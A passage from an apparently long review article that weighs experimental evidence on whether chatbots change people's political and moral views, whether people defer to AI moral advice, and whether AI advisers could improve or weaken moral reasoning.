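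The neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics. This is one of the few results here from something like a default conversation, but it's hard to interpret. The chatbot may have leaned liberal, or people may have liked the Lacey Act, one of the topics, once they learned that it restricts trade in illegally taken wildlife.

### Persuasion meant to reduce prejudice

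Some researchers have used chatbots to produce changes that they consider improvements. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. They first asked participants how much they cared about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and told the chatbot to fit its arguments to their answers. For example, it might cite medical organizations to someone who valued authority. The table gives the estimated effects, adjusted for differences between the groups, including differences in who dropped out.

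| Measure | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Support for equal rights and protections | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Willingness to take supportive action | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation. None of the effects was statistically significant after a week, and Crabtree and colleagues concluded that the gains had faded. That seems right for warmth and willingness to act, but the estimate for equal rights hardly changed. It became less certain because fewer than half of the participants returned, so the data can't show whether that effect lasted.

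Dropouts also weaken the evidence for the immediate result. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before finishing the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the others. If those who left were mostly people who resented being lectured, the remaining group would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. The results held after the usual statistical adjustments, but under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, only the effect on willingness to act remained clearly positive.

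Participants whose moral priorities matched the chatbot's arguments warmed more toward transgender people, but the researchers did not randomize how well the arguments matched. In about nine conversations out of ten, the chatbot relied most on fairness, whatever the participant cared about. The participants who got a close match were therefore often people who already cared about fairness, and they may have been easier to persuade for reasons the statistical controls missed.

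Experiments that vary the arguments give little support to moral matching. In the 77,000-person study, moral reframing did worse than a basic instruction. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Whether the participants' views improved depends partly on what counts as improvement. The immediate change was an improvement if greater support for equal rights is better. But if improvement requires better reasons, the ratings don't show whether their views improved, because the researchers chose the conclusion in advance and told the chatbot to find whatever moral argument would lead each person to it.

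### Moving everyone toward the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to bring people's views closer together. In his first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to move them to 4 (keep support at its current level). This reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect was still significant a month later. The follow-up is unusually convincing because Walter disguised it as an unrelated survey, so participants had little reason to give the answer they thought he wanted.

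The size of the effect is less certain. Walter told the control chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. If it succeeded, some of the 20 points came from the control group becoming harder to persuade. A second experiment tested persuasion on immigration. A chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments each reduced polarization by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. But those reductions were relative to people's own earlier ratings. Since Walter excluded anyone who had started at the midpoint, regression to the mean alone would probably have moved ratings somewhat toward it.

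Walter's chatbot is a real version of the hypothetical Chatbot A, which moved five people's ratings closer together. By the definition used here, it is designed to homogenize views. This is arguably also improvement, because the arguments had been fact-checked and participants said afterwards that they better understood people who disagreed with them. Also, someone who has heard only one side may well hold a more extreme view than the evidence supports.

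But a position isn't right just because it falls in the middle of a scale. "Keep the current level of support" means a different amount of aid whenever the government changes its policy. The chatbot also had two lists of arguments, one for moving conservatives toward the middle and one for moving liberals there. People who wanted to end support heard reasons to continue it, while people who wanted to increase support heard reasons not to. Both groups' ratings could meet at 4 without either group learning what the other had. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, a random sample of citizens reads the same balanced materials before discussing them. If views converge there, shared information is a more plausible explanation.

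### How much of the change is factual learning?

Suppose a man opposes raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour and then changes his mind. His factual beliefs may have changed because he learned that the increase would eliminate fewer jobs than he thought. His values may have changed, so that he cares more about low-paid workers and less about their employers. Or he may have realized that a principle he already held, that full-time work should pay enough to live on, applies here. His answer to a single question about the minimum wage wouldn't show which of these happened.

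Research on conspiracy theories comes closest to isolating the first kind of change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then rebutted that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A person who stops believing that officials planned a terrorist attack will probably also stop blaming them for it. Her moral judgment of the officials improves because she is better informed, but she condemns murder as much as she did before.

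Crabtree and colleagues suggest that conversations aimed at prejudice may have less lasting effects than those that correct facts. However, in the 2026 British experiments on political persuasion, conversations full of factual claims lost most of their effect within ten months. A possible explanation is that the conspiracy chatbot removed the specific reason for a belief, while the political chatbots added many new claims that people later forgot.

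For policy views, factual beliefs probably account for a good part of the change. Instructions to use facts made chatbots more persuasive in the largest study, and in Walter's experiments people who said they had learned something new changed their views more. It isn't possible to say what percentage of the change came from facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, but this describes why some chatbots persuaded more than others, not how much of the average person's change came from facts. Values or how people apply them also seem to matter, judging by the budget task and by the minimum wage and tuition experiments, in which moral appeals worked about as well as evidence.

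Not all of the change in factual beliefs can be learning, since some of the claims were false and many of the true ones were one-sided. People's own reports are little help in measuring learning, because in the 2026 British experiments, feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Researchers would need to test what people knew before and after, as studies of political knowledge do.

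Learning facts can explain much less of the change in the moral experiments. A trolley problem states the relevant facts. Participants might still doubt that pushing the stranger would stop the trolley, and a chatbot could reassure them. But the rule-based and outcome-based chatbots moved people in opposite directions on the same 20 dilemmas. Most of those participants must have changed how they weighed harm against benefit, or deferred to the chatbot.

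## Do people follow the reasons or the adviser?

When a chatbot changes someone's moral view, it matters whether she weighed its reasons or deferred to it. If she weighed the reasons, she can apply them to cases the chatbot never mentioned and give up the view if they turn out to be bad, but if she deferred, she has no reasons to apply or check.

### The case against moral deference

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question, even when that person is reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Few people mind relying on the map app, but relying on "Google Morals" to decide whether to eat meat seems like a mistake.

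Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief. If a friend's advice helps a woman see for herself why something is wrong, she hasn't deferred, because her own reasons now sustain the belief that the advice prompted.

Someone who defers may lack understanding. According to *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, and do the same in similar cases.

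Suppose a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. If he understands why he should keep his word, he will see that the same reason counts against renting out a flat to a higher bidder after shaking hands on a deal with someone else, and that it no longer applies if his uncle has changed his mind. If a chatbot just told him to sell to his uncle, he may know the right answer but be unable to do either. People mostly learn these skills through practice, as they learn to swim, so a chatbot can't simply give them to him.

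Hills also thinks his action would have less moral worth, since he would be doing the right thing because the chatbot said so, not for the reasons that make it right.

Howell's own objection is about character. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but someone who believes he should help the needy only because an adviser said so may not care about them or connect this belief with anything else he thinks. Roger Crisp, whom Landes and colleagues cite, also thinks deference conflicts with virtue. Hills is not fully convinced, because a person can see for himself that helping is right and still not care. Taking a reliable adviser's word might even be a first step toward caring.

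Some kinds of deference are more troubling than others. Howell sees little wrong with trusting a scientist about whether an animal can suffer and then drawing a moral conclusion. He is more uneasy about a believer who values both honesty and honoring her parents but asks a priest how to weigh one against the other. He worries most about people who adopt a new value on someone's say-so. A user who asks a chatbot for a verdict without reasons may be unable to tell whether it has applied her values or different ones.

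### When deferring is right

Even Howell thinks people should sometimes defer. Young children have to, and adults who lack a moral sense should. He thinks the fault lies in the person who needs to defer, and that deferring itself may be perfectly right.

Hills recounts an example from the philosopher Karen Jones in which Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Jones argues that when women tell him a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

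David Enoch argues more generally in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to a moral expert. In an invented example, a manager judges hard cases correctly 70% of the time and her adviser 90% of the time. By deferring, she cuts her risk of error from 30% to 10%. If she works everything out herself for the sake of her own moral understanding, her employees bear three times the risk.

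Hills accepts part of this. She thinks some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. There is also a middle way between working alone and accepting a verdict. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that one person can pass moral reasons on to another, who can then act for those reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a cooperative exchange can produce understanding where simple deference can't.

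Enoch's argument works only if the adviser is more reliable than the person who defers. To defer sensibly, people therefore have to give some thought to how good the adviser is, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Does the adviser's record matter?

Landes and colleagues tested this in two studies. In Study 1, 189 British participants judged six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). Before each judgment they read four sentences of advice, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a human with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the human as more reliable, but the label did not significantly affect how much the advice swayed them.

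That doesn't prove the two advisers were equally persuasive, because the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between them, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The finding is more convincing alongside the earlier experiments on trolley problems and military cadets, which also found little or no difference between human and AI advice.

The 12-country study found that people say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found the same in four studies with 2,604 participants. In these four studies, even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human. If people followed moral advice because they trusted the adviser, this distrust should have made AI advice less persuasive.

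Study 2 gave people a much stronger reason for distrust. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma about selling either a laptop or a used car, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. It advised one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless chatbot's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot, and judged the dilemma again.

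Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, counting moves in either direction. This figure therefore includes people who moved away from the advice and people whose answers would have varied anyway. The average changes below are sums of estimates from the researchers' statistical model. A plus sign means answers became more altruistic.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
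|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Absurd | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The adviser that had given absurd answers was at least as persuasive as the one that had given useful answers. Altruistic and selfish advice from the useful adviser moved people about 24 points apart. Allowing for sampling error, the absurd answers could have reduced that gap by at most about 5 points.

So people did not defer in the way Enoch's argument would justify, which is to follow advisers who have shown themselves reliable. But after reading the sensible advice, the group that had received absurd answers raised its rating of the adviser's quality from −33 to about 0, so people were apparently judging the advice in front of them more than the adviser.

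### Do the reasons matter?

If the advice itself persuades people, it might do so through its reasons. In Study 3, 663 participants talked with the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. One group got the reasons used in the earlier studies. A second got only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the text about as long. A third got absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and may resent being sold cheaply, or that fortune-telling squirrels predict fame for whoever gets the higher price.

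| Advice | Average change |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | −9.9 |
| No reasons | −6.9 |
| Absurd reasons | +6.9 |

(The researchers reported the second and third figures. The first follows from the 8.4-point shift they reported for the first two groups combined.)

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues concluded that good reasons were no more persuasive than none. But the study measured this difference imprecisely. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 7 points for the added effect of good reasons, so they may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

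The "good" reasons were also weak: the man could spend the extra $100 on future upgrades or personal development, and his uncle would probably understand. Participants in Study 1 rated the selfish advice 39 out of 100 on average and the altruistic advice 79. Someone who considered these reasons carefully might well have given them little weight. A fairer test would use reasons that people find convincing on reflection.

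People given absurd reasons ended up about 14 points away from those given a bare recommendation, so they were reading the advice and reacting to it. It's less clear that absurd reasons pushed people in the opposite direction. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and no group judged the dilemma twice without advice. If people tend to become more altruistic when they consider the dilemma again, the absurd advice may have had no effect.

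*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* provides stronger evidence that arguments add little. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people the bridge version of the trolley problem, with advice ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some participants saw the full answer and others saw only the sentence with the recommendation. The advice was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then judged it right to push the stranger.

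| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Averaged over the two sources, opposite recommendations moved people 50 percentage points apart when they came with an argument and about 56 points apart when they didn't. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that the arguments could have widened the gap by about 3 points at most. This result is much firmer than Study 3's, but it comes from one very artificial dilemma and an early chatbot, whose arguments may have been weaker than those of current models. The analysis also left out people who couldn't later identify the adviser and the advice, as in the researchers' first trolley experiment.

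Participants rated advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. The researchers suspect that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and then persuade themselves that it was plausible. Among people who followed identical advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible. The researchers take this as evidence for their explanation, because they think these people were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority.

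This evidence is weak because the comparison includes only people who followed the advice. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only if she finds it plausible first. The researchers reply that random assignment makes this unlikely, but they randomly assigned the source of the advice, not whether people followed it. The published version, *Justification optional*, concludes more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape" from a dilemma.

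### An experiment in which reasons helped

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result with 165 participants in Russia, including a control group that received no advice. Before answering each trolley-style dilemma, the other participants heard an answer from what they believed was an AI but was actually an experimenter playing recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, this answer went against common moral norms. People conformed more when the supposed AI added a sentence or two of justification than when it gave only its answer, a large difference of 0.80 standard deviations.

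In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers called it soulless or insufficiently trained, while some who had also heard its reasons credited it with knowledge of ethics. People may therefore stop following unexplained answers once they sound like mistakes. But pushing a stranger off a bridge also goes against what most people think, and in that case a recommendation without reasons worked as well as one with an argument. Perhaps people can accept one surprising answer without an explanation, but a dozen in a row make the AI seem broken.

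The result is also open to doubt because the groups had only about 40 people each and the measure of conformity is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues scored people as more conformist the closer their answers were to "predicted" answers derived from the control group, but they had designed the AI's answers to contradict that group.

### Is it deference?

Landes and colleagues propose that people follow a recommendation if it "seems good enough". On this account, people reject obviously ridiculous advice, but they don't check whether the chatbot has been reliable or think hard about its reasons. They defer to one piece of advice at a time. The main evidence is that recommendations without reasons worked about as well as those with reasons, so the recommendation itself must have been persuasive.

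But a recommendation can also persuade people by making them think of reasons themselves. The bare recommendation in Study 3 was to "sell the laptop for more money", which already contains the main reason for doing it, and the restatement that followed included both prices. In the trolley experiment, the ChatGPT answers followed a question about sacrificing one person to save five. People can see without an explanation why $300 is better than $200 or why five lives matter more than one. If the recommendation made them give these considerations more weight, they did not defer by Howell's definition, because their own reasons sustained the new view.

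This would also explain why AdviceAI's record made no difference. A person who checks a suggestion against her own reasons doesn't need to know whether the source is reliable, just as she can take a good point from someone she distrusts. Deference explains the result less well, because people would have to overlook absurd answers from a few minutes earlier but react strongly to absurdity in the current one. They could do this if they judged each answer separately, but then they wouldn't be treating the chatbot as much of an authority.

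The deference account more easily explains the effect of the absurd reasons in Study 3. If people just needed a reminder that $300 is more than $200, mentioning squirrels shouldn't have mattered much, since that advice also mentioned the higher price. The simpler explanation is that the absurd reasons made people stop trusting the recommendation, though they might instead have distracted people from the sensible reason or made the selfish option itself look ridiculous.

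Participants' accounts of their own thinking don't establish whether they followed the reasons or the adviser. In Study 3, people who received good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their answers did not change significantly more. Participants also largely said the advice had not affected them.

People care about an adviser's reasons at least when they choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers responding to everyday dilemmas. Participants most often preferred the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and the option those values favored, and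 29% for the one that matched only the option. Participants were evidently reading the reasons and were open to disagreement. But seeing three answers side by side invites comparison, and the study didn't measure whether any of the advisers changed their minds.

The evidence suggests that people respond to the specific recommendation and check it only lightly. They don't seem to treat the chatbot as a trusted authority. Nor do they seem to change their minds mainly because its arguments convince them, at least when the advice is short and the considerations are familiar. It is still unclear whether they defer to the recommendation or supply their own reasons for it. Researchers could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had decided which option the chatbot recommended. Nobody has reason to defer to a coin, so if the recommendation still influenced people, it would probably be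 because it got them thinking.

Stated reasons may matter more when they are new to the listener. In the largest study of political persuasion, chatbots were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, many of which people probably hadn't heard before. The dilemmas in the advice experiments already included almost all the relevant information. Participants in those experiments also had no chance to question the moral advice, and their judgments were measured right away. Landes and colleagues suspect that the changes they found may be short-lived. In the experiment with rule-based and outcome-based chatbots, people could argue back, and most of the change lasted two weeks. They may have kept the reasons as well as the verdicts, but this is uncertain because the dilemmas were repeated.

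## Do chatbots help people reason better about morality?

Some philosophers hope AI could make people better at finding and weighing moral reasons for themselves. They developed most of their proposals before ChatGPT existed, and they disagree about how much of the thinking to leave to AI.

To compare the proposals, suppose Maya's brother asks to borrow $1,000 to repair the car he drives to work. He never repaid her last loan, and she had planned to give the $1,000 to charity.

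### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who wants to recycle her cup may throw it in the wrong bin because she doesn't recognize the material. People also apply their principles unevenly. In the 1990s, plague outbreaks in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death.

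The proposed adviser would ask the user what she considers right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. It would collect the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit those rules. It might find that Maya puts her family's needs ahead of strangers' but resents paying for carelessness. After checking the price of the repair and the buses to her brother's workplace, it might rank lending him cash below paying the garage directly.

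If Maya had said that everyone's welfare counts equally, the adviser might tell her to give the $1,000 to charity and let her brother take the bus. She may find this repellent. Giubilini and Savulescu think such clashes are useful, because she would have to reconsider either her principle or her judgment about her brother. When people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together, philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. In Giubilini and Savulescu's own example, the adviser tells a utilitarian to give away half his income, and he settles on a third.

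An adviser like this would work as well for a selfish user as for a generous one, so Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to build in filters, for example against advice to kill or steal. Within those limits, the adviser could follow each user's own moral outlook, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. If it worked, people's views would become more coherent and better informed without necessarily becoming more alike.

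### An assistant that asks questions

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that this adviser would leave its users no better at moral thinking. Maya would enter her values and then accept or reject a verdict without needing to understand how it followed from them. So without the adviser, she would probably decide the next case as she would have before using it.

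Lara and Deckers instead proposed a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's answers and gives no verdict. Suppose Maya says she will refuse because her brother can't be trusted with money. The assistant might ask whether he was careless last time or had lost his job, and whether they both understood the money to be a loan. It might also ask whether she would refuse a close friend with the same record, or how the refusal would look to her brother. These questions test her facts, concepts, consistency and grasp of another person's point of view. The assistant could also tell her what the main ethical theories imply, without favoring any.

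Lara expects that this practice would eventually let people reason well without the assistant. He admits that many users won't enjoy having a machine expose their confusions and that the method will suit only people who already see some value in examining their lives.

### Several advisers that disagree

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, doubt that neutral questioning can teach practical wisdom, and they point out that Socrates had opinions of his own. They propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that argue with the user and with one another but leave the decision to the user. A Confucian mentor might tell Maya that her brother's need comes first, and a utilitarian one might reply that strangers need the money more. A Stoic one might point out that she controls whether she is generous but not whether he repays her.

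Volkman and Gabriels also see a dilemma for advisers like Giubilini and Savulescu's. If the adviser leaves people's values alone, it can make people only slightly more moral. If it pushes them toward better values, people who start with the wrong values must either obey it or carry on as before. Mentors that disagree with one another avoid this dilemma because none of them has final authority.

This would make moral decisions harder, which Volkman and Gabriels consider an advantage. They would judge the results as a teacher judges a philosophy student, by how clearly, cogently, profoundly and sensitively the user takes part in moral discussion. They say whether existing chatbots could achieve this "is an empirical matter".

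Researchers could test the first adviser by checking whether people's choices fit their own principles while they use it. To test the Socratic assistant or the mentors, researchers would have to check whether people reason better about a new problem without the AI.

### People like the advice

Most of the favorable evidence concerns how good AI advice seems. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the "Ethicist" advice column in *The New York Times*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

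In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate ten pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one written by GPT-4 and the other by a person. Without knowing that GPT-4 was involved, participants generally preferred its explanations. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they could afterwards tell which was which about 80% of the time. Most cited word choice and length as clues.

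*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to this study, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style. The human explanations came from university students, who may not have polished their answers. Style is less likely to explain the result of the comparison with Appiah, a professional writer, though readers may still prefer a chatbot's manner.

Even if the advice is excellent, these ratings don't show that it improved anyone's views. A reader may admire advice because it confirms what she already thought, or accept a good conclusion but be unable to explain it the next day. Tests of the models have a similar weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that such tests focus mainly on whether the models' judgments match people's.

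### Chatbots can teach people facts

There is better evidence that chatbots inform people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to use either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Before and after the research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

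Researching the statements with a chatbot or a search engine increased people's belief in the true ones and reduced their belief in the false ones. The gap in belief between true and false statements grew by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with an average gap of 0.67. It grew by 0.02 more for chatbot users than for search users (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

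Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the chatbot and the search engine worked equally well. Their best estimate supports this, but the interval is wide enough that the chatbot's benefit could have been anywhere from about a third smaller than the search engine's to about 50% larger. They note that the interval contains the range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible, but a test of equivalence normally requires the interval to lie inside that range.

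In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey got a similar result with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

In the British experiment, doing research also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same size whether they used a chatbot or search, so it doesn't seem peculiar to chatbots. Some of it may be improvement, if the facts people learned support more progressive policies. It could also come from a slant in what both tools showed them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

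Better information could help Maya, who may not know what the repair should cost or why her brother didn't repay her. But she could know all of this and still hold him to a standard she would never apply to a friend.

### Few trials measure moral reasoning

Very few trials have tested whether chatbots improve moral reasoning. No published experiment seems to have had some people practise with a Socratic moral assistant and others receive verdicts, then tested both groups on new dilemmas without AI.

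The closest evidence comes mostly from teaching. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that nursing students taught with AI scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on ethical awareness and decision-making than other students, but this estimate combines only two studies. In *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, also from 2026, reading and Gitaverse, a chatbot that teaches traditional philosophical texts through dialogue, each improved people's understanding of moral concepts more than passive exposure did. However, people who understand a concept such as fairness may still apply it badly.

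Some study designs can't show what caused an improvement. In *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course*, students learning about bioethics chose whether to use a language model and which one, so any later difference between the groups might reflect differences between the students who chose each option.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, a 2025 experiment, gave some discussion groups an AI teammate that disagreed with them and others a supportive one. The groups with the disagreeing teammate discussed the issue in slightly broader moral terms, while those with the supportive teammate made more claims that were grounded and qualified. Disagreement may therefore help people see more sides of a question, though one contrarian teammate is a poor substitute for the several mentors with developed views that Volkman and Gabriels propose.

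Socratic questioning isn't clearly the best approach. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, gave language models different personas and compared their dialogues across six moral scenarios. The Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection in existential dilemmas, but a "virtue exemplar" did best overall. A "guardian angel" did best in bioethical crises, where it offered emotional support. Prompting reflection during a dialogue also doesn't necessarily improve someone's later reasoning.

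AI may help people treat their opponents better without giving moral advice. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during online political arguments. People could send a suggestion, edit their message or keep the original. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and strengthened people's commitment to democratic reciprocity, which roughly means giving opponents the hearing one wants for oneself. These effects are closer to perspective-taking than to moral reasoning in general.

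*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a trial of essay writing, offers a good model for future work. It randomly assigned students to a chatbot that used a structured Socratic method or to an ordinary tutoring chatbot. Neither chatbot was allowed to write the essay, and the researchers introduced both as "the chatbot", so students had no reason to expect more from one than the other. A similar trial on moral issues could show whether the Socratic questions themselves help.

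A study of whether chatbots improve moral reasoning would have to measure more than the conversation. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance* (Sánchez, 2026) calls the promise of Socratic AI in medical education "plausible but unproven" and warns of a "mimicry trap", in which a system asks fluent, Socratic-sounding questions but only delivers content.

Ordinary teaching is a demanding benchmark for chatbots. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* reports on a four-week course module that included discussion of dilemmas. Students who took it scored 0.75 standard deviations higher on judgments about the ethics of AI than students whose coursework was unchanged, and they kept part of that gain four weeks later. The nursing figure of 0.50 is smaller, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

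### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Moral education ought to affect what people do as well as what they say. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether it does with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. Some students discussed the ethics of eating meat, and the rest discussed charitable giving. The meat group read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed both sides for 50 minutes, and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms.

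The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think that eating less factory-farmed meat is morally better. If those philosophers are right, good reasoning should move students mainly toward that view. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

The researchers also obtained campus dining-card records for 495 of the students. The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

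| Group | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed eating meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |

The result is more convincing because Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases wouldn't detectably change. He had earlier found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors but report eating about as much meat. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that meat purchases showed no sign of rising again during the two months of monitoring. As a second measure, students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only 10% of those who used them in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan item.

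The experiment doesn't establish that better reasoning caused the change. The researchers couldn't fully randomize which students discussed which topic, and vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions of meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teaching assistant's students to 59% among another's. Some students may have followed a teacher they liked, just as chatbot users may defer to a recommendation. Among students who hadn't watched a video, 38% of the meat group agreed, compared with 27% of the charity group, so the video doesn't fully explain the difference.

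Still, this experiment recorded everyday choices over weeks, which the trials of AI in ethics teaching have not done. Researchers could usefully repeat it with a chatbot in place of the human discussion and check the same kind of receipts.

### Could relying on AI weaken moral skill?

Critics worry that people who rely on AI advisers will become worse at moral judgment, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Volkman and Gabriels, who draw on her work, argue that moral judgment is a skill that involves both feeling and thought. Skills need practice and coaching, so people who stop exercising their judgment will probably lose some of it. That would make them less able to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

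An adviser could improve someone's decisions while weakening her skills. Maya might treat her brother more fairly with an adviser's help but not know what to do without it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to use it to become more intelligent.

There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. To test for it, researchers would need to measure people's unaided moral reasoning before and after some of them had relied on a chatbot for months. The experiments on moral advice lasted a few weeks at most and recorded people's judgments, not their skill. In some of these experiments, people followed a bare recommendation about as readily as one with reasons. Transcripts of real conversations also include users who keep asking a chatbot what they should do.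 These people may be missing chances to practise moral reasoning, but that doesn't show their abilities have declined.

The argument also assumes that the chatbot replaces thinking that people would otherwise have done. Maya might otherwise have asked her mother and done as she was told, or refused without thinking about it. In those cases, even a chatbot that gave verdicts would not deprive her of practice, and one that explained its verdicts might give her some.

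Defenders of AI advisers reply that the effect depends on the design. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) take the risk of deskilling seriously but argue that advisers can improve people's moral motivation by inspiring them to act well instead of merely telling them what to do. Lara's assistant also gives users practice, since they have to propose and defend their own answers.

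This is a good answer to the claim that AI advice must weaken moral skill. It is less reassuring about existing chatbots, which will often give a verdict to anyone who asks. If Lara is right that his assistant would mainly attract people who already value self-examination, the people who most need the practice will be the least likely to use it. An adult at home can also tell the chatbot to skip the questions, whereas a teacher can require students to work through them.

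## Do chatbots share a moral outlook, and do users converge on it?

People who take a moral question to friends, relatives or clergy often get different answers from each. A few companies' chatbots now serve hundreds of millions of people, so if those chatbots give similar moral answers, views could become more alike across whole populations. For that to happen, the models have to share a moral outlook, what people write has to move toward it, and their beliefs have to follow. Each step can happen without the next. For example, a woman might let a chatbot soften her comment about immigration without changing her mind.

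### A narrower range of verdicts and values

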